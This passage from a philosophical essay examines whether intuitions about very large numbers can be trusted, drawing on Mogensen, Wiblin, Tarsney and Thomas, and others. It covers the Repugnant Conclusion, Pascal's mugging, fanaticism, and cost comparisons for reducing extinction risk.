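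Sceptics could reply that people can't tell an unreachable threshold from no threshold. If *a* were 0.2, the required audience would be 10³⁰, and anyone who imagined ever larger crowds would give up long before that and might conclude that numbers make no difference. This explanation is coherent but goes beyond the evidence of diminishing sensitivity, because over a range of a few thousand lives, a curve that rises slowly without limit can look much like one approaching a ceiling.

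### The brain's number systems

Psychologists commonly distinguish two basic ways of representing number that don't depend on counting. One keeps exact track of up to about three or four objects. The other, the approximate number system, gives people and many other animals a rough sense of how many things are in larger collections. Its accuracy depends on the ratio between the numbers being compared, so telling 10 dots from 20 is about as easy as telling 100 from 200, but telling 100 from 110 is harder.

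A system that tells numbers apart by their ratio does not make all large numbers feel alike, even if people have an exact sense only of numbers up to four. Five million and five billion differ by a factor of a thousand, so they should be easier to tell apart than 10 and 20, if the system can represent them at all. The system would struggle to tell a trillion from a trillion and one, which people can easily do by using number words.

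The limits of these systems might still affect people who reason with words and numerals. *Intuitive numbers guide decisions* reports that spoken numerals activate a brain area associated with the basic sense of quantity. Many researchers believe this sense is the foundation of human mathematical reasoning. But this sense does not directly support fractions, probabilities or the precise numbers that many decisions require, and researchers have done little work on how people process these.

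People's intuitive sense of "500 million" may therefore have some of the vagueness of the approximate system. That could make their moral judgements imprecise, but vagueness alone does not explain why the judgements would favour Jones. Sceptics also need evidence that people judge the case by this sense and make little use of what they know about the number's size.

### Single victims

According to Caviola and Greene, a single identifiable victim can sometimes provoke a stronger reaction than 100 "statistical" victims. This may matter in the World Cup case, where Jones is named and his hand is crushed, while the viewers are anonymous. Sympathy for him could make the choice seem easier than it is.

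However, the effect fits large number scepticism poorly. Going from one identified person to 100 unidentified people changes both the number of people and whether they are identified, and most people have a fair grasp of 100. The effect also can't explain why people reject the Repugnant Conclusion, which compares two enormous populations and identifies nobody in either. Nor can it explain why many people reject the claim, which Pummer argues against, that enough hangnail pains would be worse than two years of torture, since they know nothing about the torture victim.

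Researchers could easily check how much the effect contributes to the verdict about Jones by giving some participants the original story and telling others only that "one person" will suffer the shocks. If both groups gave the same verdict, sympathy for an identified victim would not explain it.

If the verdicts differed, sceptics would still have to argue that identification is morally irrelevant. Johann Frick holds that someone who is certain to suffer has a stronger claim, which offers some support for thinking that identification is relevant.

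### Picturing one viewer

Wiblin suggested to 80,000 Hours that people decide how bad something is by picturing a single instance of it. They picture one person receiving electric shocks and one person watching football, and the shocks are plainly worse. When they hear that there are 500 million viewers, they picture one viewer again and feel the same as before, so they conclude that no number of viewers would change their minds.

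Mogensen objected that if people could picture only one life at a time, as this theory claims, they would think it no better to save five people than one, yet most people favour saving the five. Wiblin answered that seeing one and five side by side may prompt a different process, in which people compare the numbers directly. But people also see Jones and the audience side by side, so Wiblin would also need to explain why they don't compare the numbers there.

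Some trade-offs make the theory harder to believe. Pummer allows that 10,000 hangnail pains may seem worse than one second of torture, and Huemer judges that a thousand years of mild pleasure is better than one second of ecstasy. Someone who pictured only a single hangnail or a single moment of mild pleasure would not make these judgments.

Wiblin then proposed a weaker version. People may try to picture bigger and bigger crowds and feel some pull from the viewers' side, until they can't picture any more. If the crowd still doesn't outweigh Jones's pain at that point, they may decide that no crowd could. Mogensen accepted that something like this might be true, but doubted that mental pictures determine people's judgements. He said most people would think it better to save a trillion and one people than a trillion, although nobody can picture the difference.

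The trillion example shows that people can use numbers they can't picture. But as Wiblin noted, they can reach the answer by reasoning that saving one more person is better. They have no such simple rule for deciding how many viewers, if any, would outweigh Jones's pain. The example therefore doesn't refute the weaker version of Wiblin's hypothesis, which is about trade-offs between number and severity.

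### What surveys have found

There is limited evidence about how many people share these intuitions, though philosophers often say that "many people" do. Caviola and Greene summarise *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), which Caviola wrote with Althaus, Mogensen and Goodwin. Participants thought it good to add a happy person to the world. When everyone was equally happy, they preferred larger populations to smaller ones.

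When levels of happiness differed, some participants cared more about the average than the total. For example, people may prefer a world of 1,000 maximally happy individuals to one of 100,000 who are half as happy, although the larger world contains fifty times as much happiness. Lives at half the maximum could be very good, so this choice is far from the one in the Repugnant Conclusion. But it suggests that people might also reject that conclusion because they compare averages, which would lead them to prefer the flourishing world no matter how well they grasped the size of the other one.

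A focus on averages also led some participants to favour adding suffering people to a miserable world, as long as the newcomers suffered less than those already there. Participants focused less on averages when they thought more carefully. These findings may be a good reason to distrust some intuitions against the Repugnant Conclusion, but large number sceptics give a different one. Caviola and Greene conclude that intuitions in population ethics often conflict and depend on how researchers frame the question.

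Less is known about the intuition that many small benefits can't outweigh one grave harm. Citing Mogensen's chapter, Caviola and Greene call it an open question whether this intuition is widely held. Wiblin said he would like to see a survey of a random sample of the public.

### A test for a ceiling

A survey of that kind would show how common the intuition is, but not whether it comes from a failure to grasp numbers. Mogensen has in mind an inappropriate upper bound on people's responses to number. To find it, researchers would have to distinguish people who can't respond to a larger audience from people who think a larger audience should make no difference.

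One possible experiment would begin with harms that participants already agree to add up. Suppose someone judges that fifty people each losing a leg would be about as bad as one death. Researchers could then show the same person much larger disasters side by side, such as a million deaths and various numbers of lost legs, and ask which is worse and by how much. They could then repeat this with a billion deaths. If the person's standards stay the same, they should judge 50 million lost legs to be about as bad as a million deaths, and 50 billion about as bad as a billion.

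The participant would also judge cases like Jones's, with audiences of the same sizes. If the participant's responses stopped rising at a similar point in both sets of cases, sceptics would have strong evidence, because a belief that trivial benefits can't outweigh grave harms would not explain why someone stopped responding to additional lost legs. If responses kept rising for lost legs and deaths but stayed flat for football viewers, an inability to grasp the numbers would be a poor explanation of the verdict about Jones.

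Participants might pass the first part by multiplying by fifty, without any feel for the numbers. Asking for quick ratings would make this harder, but it might also stop them from using numbers in the abstract way that Mogensen thinks could guide moral judgement. Researchers could therefore run the experiment both with and without time to calculate. They could also compare people who form vivid mental images with people who form few or none. If the verdict about Jones depends on how large a crowd someone can picture, these two groups should respond differently as the audience grows.

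## What the dispute means for astronomical stakes

The dispute matters for arguments that rest on the size of the future. However, Mogensen does not mention Pascal's mugging or AI in the chapter's abstract, and neither came up when he discussed the chapter with 80,000 Hours. Wiblin came closest, with his comparison of huge numbers and tiny fractions.

Kowalczyk, in *Saving Fanaticism*, cites an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who does not necessarily endorse its conclusion. Humanity could thrive on Earth for another billion years, so lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one per cent might be a hundred times as important as directly saving a million lives. These figures imply about 10¹⁶ future lives:

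10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives, or 100 million in expectation.

The calculation uses the number of future lives, the value of each life, and the change in the probability that those lives will exist. Its decision rule is to multiply the three and choose the option with the larger product. Intuitions about Jones or the Repugnant Conclusion can't show that the estimates of the number of lives or the change in probability are wrong. But they may count against the assumption that each extra life adds as much value as the last, or against the decision rule.

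### Whether value keeps adding up

On the total view, a future with a thousand times as many equally good lives is a thousand times as valuable. If Mogensen is right, the intuition against the Repugnant Conclusion may still count against this view.

Someone can reject the Repugnant Conclusion and still think that a vast, flourishing future has astronomical value. Critical-level utilitarianism, for example, subtracts a fixed amount *c* from each person's welfare before adding up. If *c* is 5, adding lives at level 1 makes the world worse, so no number of them could be better than a flourishing world. But a life at level 100 contributes 95, and 10¹⁶ such lives contribute 10¹⁶ times as much.

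The stakes shrink only if extra lives add less and less. This happens on average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average welfare. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, imagine 10 billion people at welfare level 1. We could raise them all to level 2, or create new people at level 1.5. On the total view, creating new people is better if there are enough of them. On the average view, raising the existing people is better, because the average would stay below 1.5 however many new people we created.

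However, Tarsney and Thomas show that this contrast can disappear once we count everyone the choice does not affect, such as past people and animals. Suppose this background population is 10 trillion animals at welfare level 0, and we could create 100 billion new people.

| Option | Total welfare | Average without the animals | Average with the animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 10 billion | 1 | 0.001 |
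| Raise everyone to level 2 | 20 billion | 2 | 0.002 |
| Create 100 billion people at level 1.5 | 160 billion | 1.45 | 0.016 |

With the animals included, the average view agrees with the total view that creating the new people is best. Neither option changes the total population much, so the average rises roughly in proportion to the welfare added. More generally, as the background population grows, average utilitarianism converges on critical-level utilitarianism, with the background's average welfare as the critical level. Tarsney and Thomas prove that several egalitarian theories similarly converge on views that add up welfare but give extra weight to the worse off.

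How large the background must be depends on the populations being compared. In the example, the average can't exceed 1.5 however many people we create, so creating them is at most about 1,500 times as great an improvement as raising everyone to level 2. A larger background would raise this limit. Tarsney and Thomas note that trillions of vertebrates and quintillions of insects and other animals have been alive at any recent time, and argue that the real background is at least substantially larger than the present human population. On their account, this makes avoiding extinction substantially more important on the average view, and makes a generalised version of the Repugnant Conclusion harder to avoid. For people who move from the total view to the average view because of their intuition, little may therefore change in practice.

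### An intuition that counts against a vast future

Intuitions about large numbers can also make a large future look worse. Mogensen uses one as a premise in *The weight of suffering* (2022). The "Reverse Repugnant Conclusion" is the claim that some vast population of people whose lives are almost worth living would be worse than ten billion long lives of unrelieved agony. Many people find this very hard to believe, and would presumably accept instead that some population of tortured lives is worse than *any* number of mildly bad ones.

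Mogensen's other main premise is that enough bad lives can outweigh any number of good lives, even if each bad life is only just not worth living. He also assumes that any two populations can be compared, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that which outcome is better does not depend on people the choice does not affect.

Suppose one tortured life were at least as good as some number *k* of mildly bad lives. Then two tortured lives would be at least as good as 2*k* mildly bad ones, and ten billion would be at least as good as ten billion times *k*, which contradicts the first premise. So one tortured life must be worse than any number of mildly bad lives. By the second premise, some number of mildly bad lives would outweigh all the good lives in any future. Replacing those mildly bad lives with one tortured life would make the outcome worse still, so adding even one tortured life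 makes the world worse, no matter how many blissful lives come with it.

This conclusion seems to favour extinction, because a long future will almost certainly contain some tortured lives. Mogensen does not endorse it, and he notes that we may have strong reasons to preserve humanity that do not depend on which populations are better. He also considers giving up the assumption that all populations can be compared. Without that assumption, the argument supports only the weaker conclusion that some larger number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, would outweigh everything good. A vast future could easily contain that many. Mogensen cites an estimate of 10²⁸ expected future people. For fewer than ten billion of them to have tortured lives in expectation, each person's chance of such a life would have to be below one in a billion billion.

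Large number sceptics can easily reject the argument, since both of its main premises are about unlimited numbers of lives. Even if people can grasp such numbers well enough, they have to give up one of these premises, accept the conclusion about torture, or reject another of the argument's assumptions. Mogensen suggests that the argument may be a reason to accept the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion despite its repugnance. Another option is to hold that some lives are so good that no number of barely bad lives can outweigh them.

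### Mogensen's doubts about longtermism

Mogensen told 80,000 Hours that he is probably more sceptical of longtermism than many people in effective altruism. He distinguished two versions of strong longtermism. The axiological version is roughly that the acts that do the most good do so because of their potential effects on the far future. The deontic version is that right acts are mostly right because of such effects. A consequentialist who accepts the axiological version has to accept the deontic one, but Mogensen is not a consequentialist, and he mainly doubts the deontic version.

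Mogensen is attracted to the view that nobody has a duty to create happy people just so that the world contains more welfare. He also leans towards a more controversial view about choosing which of two people to create. If one would live happily to 80 and the other happily to 30, then on this view it would be better to create the first but not wrong to create the second.

Mogensen has also argued that people may care somewhat more about their nearer descendants, much as they may care more about their own families. He thinks this can justify something like discounting future welfare, but not at the constant exponential rate economists commonly use, which eventually gives distant people almost no weight.

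None of these doubts depends on whether people can grasp large numbers. In the choice between the two possible lives, only one person is born either way. A critic could therefore convince Mogensen that large number scepticism is true without giving him any reason to accept deontic longtermism.

### Pascal's mugging

The rule of multiplying value by probability causes difficulties of its own. In a story by Bostrom, a mugger persuades Pascal to give up his wallet for a tiny chance of an enormous reward. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, continues the story as a dialogue between Pascal and his friend Arnauld. The mugger has claimed magical powers and offered 10¹⁸ days of happy life. Pascal gives him a one in 10¹⁶ chance of being honest, values every extra happy day equally, and considers his wallet worth one such day. The expected gain is:

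10¹⁸ days × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 days.

Pascal therefore hands over his wallet and thinks he has a bargain. Arnauld points out that a mugger can always get a victim to do this by asking how likely the victim thinks he is to deliver a reward, and then promising a large enough one.

Most people would keep the wallet. They rely on an intuition about a very large number, since 10¹⁸ days is about 2.7 quadrillion years, and a large number sceptic could say that they have failed to appreciate the offer. If that charge is unproven, the intuition is some evidence that Pascal has made a mistake, though it doesn't show which one. He may be wrong to value the last day as much as the first, or wrong to multiply.

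Arnauld hopes that Pascal can protect himself by allowing for errors in his estimates. Suppose half of all muggers have a one in 10¹⁶ chance of being honest and half have a one in 10²⁰ chance, but Pascal can only guess which sort he has met. Each mugger offers 1.5 expected days by Pascal's own estimate. If Pascal guesses the higher probability, the mugger offers 1.5 × 10¹⁶ days. Since Pascal is only guessing, the real chance is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, so the offer is worth three-quarters of a day and he should refuse. If he guesses the lower probability, the mugger offers ten thousand times as much, and the offer is worth about 7,500 days. So Pascal should plan to refuse muggers who seem relatively honest and pay those who seem especially dishonest.

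Even the first sort can get his wallet by offering more. After the correction, the original hundredfold return would still be worth about 50 days. Russell concludes that allowing for mistakes can change how large a reward must be, but that some reward is always large enough.

### Why defenders of fanaticism discount our reluctance

Fanaticism, the general view behind Pascal's decision, holds that any certain good is worse than some tiny chance of a sufficiently enormous good. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, asks whether to spend $2,000 on bednets that will certainly save one life, or on research that has a tiny chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. He feels the intuition in favour of the bednets but thinks it is poor evidence.

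His reason has the same form as large number scepticism but concerns small probabilities. He cites a finding that jurors were equally likely to convict on fingerprint evidence whether the chance of a false match was one in 100, one in 1,000 or one in a million. In another study, many people thought an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. People have also refused to pay anything to insure against a 1 per cent chance of catastrophic loss.

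The last two findings could help explain why people reject fanatical gambles, because someone who treats a small chance as no chance will undervalue them. The finding about jurors is less helpful, because someone who reacts to one in a million as if it were one in 100 would overvalue a one-in-a-million gamble. Like the sceptics whom Mogensen criticises, Wilkinson needs evidence that people err in the direction his argument requires. But he doesn't need to discredit the intuition against fanaticism completely, because his main argument is that rejecting fanaticism has worse consequences than accepting it.

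In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) illustrate the difficulty with a person on her deathbed who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for ten years with probability 0.999, then a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the reward by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1 per cent. After 50,000 trades, her chance of living for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years is less than one in 10²¹, and she dies that night. Anyone who thinks she should have kept the first ticket must either say that some trade was not an improvement or deny that "better than" is transitive.

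This argument resembles the continuum arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion, but it avoids the fallacy that Broome describes. Each step removes the same fraction of the probability, so the steps can't shrink so quickly that the probability never gets near zero. Large number scepticism is still a problem for the argument. By the tenth trade, the reward is ten billion years, and the person must weigh a further ninety billion against a small loss of probability. If people can't trust their intuitions about such trade-offs, they also can't trust the feeling that every trade is an improvement. A defender of fanaticism who uses scepticism against the reluctance to gamble would then have to support each step with a general principle instead of an intuition.

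One candidate is separability, the principle that distant lives we can't affect make no difference to which of our options is better. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021), Russell explains how Beckstead and Thomas use this principle to support the individual trades, but argues that it leads to a contradiction. Suppose that in lottery *W*, we toss a coin until it lands heads and create 2 happy lives if this takes one toss, 4 if two, 8 if three, and so on. Lotteries *X* and *Y* have the same probabilities but create one fewer life in each case, so *W* is better than either. By separability, two copies of *W*, one here and one in a distant galaxy, must be better than *X* here and *Y* there.

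But suppose an extra coin determines the results of *X* and *Y*. On heads, *X* creates one life and *Y* creates one fewer than twice as many lives as *W*. On tails, they swap. Each still has the right probabilities, but together they always create exactly as many lives as two copies of *W*. If only the number of happy lives matters, separability then implies that an outcome is better than an equally good one. Russell finds that restricted versions of the principle can still support fanaticism. He does not know whether fanaticism is true and thinks all the consistent views are very strange.

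Kowalczyk's argument starts with numbers anyone can grasp. A rescue boat can head for a small island with one person on it, which it is certain to reach, or a large island with four people, which it has a one-in-three chance of reaching. Suppose the captain doesn't know which of the five people is on which island. Each then has a 1/5 chance of surviving if he heads for the small island, and a 4/5 × 1/3 = 4/15 chance if he heads for the large one. Heading for the large island gives everyone a better chance. Since it shouldn't matter *who* survives, heading there is also better when the captain knows where everyone is.

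The same reasoning applies whenever the number of people on the large island, multiplied by the probability of reaching it, exceeds the number on the small one, so it supports fanaticism about saving lives. Because everyone faces the same harm, the argument doesn't rely on adding up trivial benefits, and someone who would rescue Jones however large the audience can accept it. The argument doesn't show that creating people is as important as saving them. Kowalczyk's conclusion is also only about which option is better, and it leaves open what the captain ought to do.

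Kowalczyk also explains people's reluctance more charitably than Wilkinson does. Suppose a reliable expert says that a small donation has a one in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion people, which is 1.25 lives in expectation. If that probability could be wrong by just one in 100 quadrillion in either direction, the true expected number of lives saved could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25. A rational person could then be quite unsure whether the donation is better than saving one life for certain, even if fanaticism is true. This seems a good explanation of hesitation, but it may not justify refusing, because the average is still 1.25 if errors in both directions are equally likely.

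### How many lives are at stake

Thorstad's objections to astronomical calculations, in contrast, are about the estimates. Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives can illustrate Thorstad's points about cumulative risk, background risk and population change.

A billion years is ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk of extinction would have to average less than about two in a million per century. Lowering the cumulative risk over the whole period by a millionth of one per cent is therefore a much greater achievement than lowering this century's risk by the same amount.

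Background risk also limits what we gain by surviving this century. If every later century carries a 1 per cent risk, humanity can expect to last about a hundred more centuries. Bostrom's figures amount to a billion lives per century, so the expected future contains 10¹¹ lives. Reducing this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ would then save about 1,000 lives in expectation, far fewer than the million we could save directly. If the population shrinks over the coming centuries, the expected number of lives saved is even lower.

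Defenders of larger estimates can reply that the present is unusually dangerous and that the risk will fall if humanity gets through it. People generally want to avoid disasters in their own lifetimes, and they may still want this millions of years from now. If the risk fell to one in a million per century, the same cut would save about 10 million lives in expectation. Even someone who gave this only a 1 per cent chance would get an expected 100,000 lives from that possibility alone, a hundred times as many as from the pessimistic forecast. A disagreement about the estimates can turn back into one about the rule, since a small probability of a huge future dominates the calculation.

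### Extinction risk and people alive now

Some arguments for reducing extinction risk don't depend on a vast future population. About 8 billion people are alive today, so a policy that lowered the risk of extinction from AI in their lifetimes by one percentage point would save 80 million of them in expectation. This calculation assigns no value to creating future people, so it doesn't depend on the total view or the Repugnant Conclusion. It doesn't depend on fanaticism either, because 1 per cent is not a tiny probability. It also involves weighing deaths against deaths, which most non-consequentialists are willing to do.

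Bednets provide a rough comparison. Wilkinson cites a 2019 estimate that the Against Malaria Foundation prevented one child's death for every $3,710 it received. At that price, saving 80 million lives would cost about $300 billion. If we count only deaths averted, a programme that achieved the one-point cut for less would be a better use of money than bednets. Whether any programme could do so depends on how large the risk is and how well the available measures work, and we can't judge either from intuitions about large numbers.

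A single donor again faces tiny probabilities. Suppose the programme costs exactly $300 billion and each dollar lowers the risk by the same amount. A donor who gives it $3,710 instead of buying bednets gives up saving one child's life for roughly a one in 8 billion chance of saving everyone. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, observes that it is hard to find a view that undermines mainstream longtermist projects without also undermining ordinary behaviour such as voting or fastening a seatbelt. A voter, too, has very little chance of changing the result, but may reasonably vote because so many people would be affected. On Kowalczyk's argument, the donor is in the same position as the captain, with one person on the small island and 8 billion on the large one. At this price, the two choices are then almost exactly equal.
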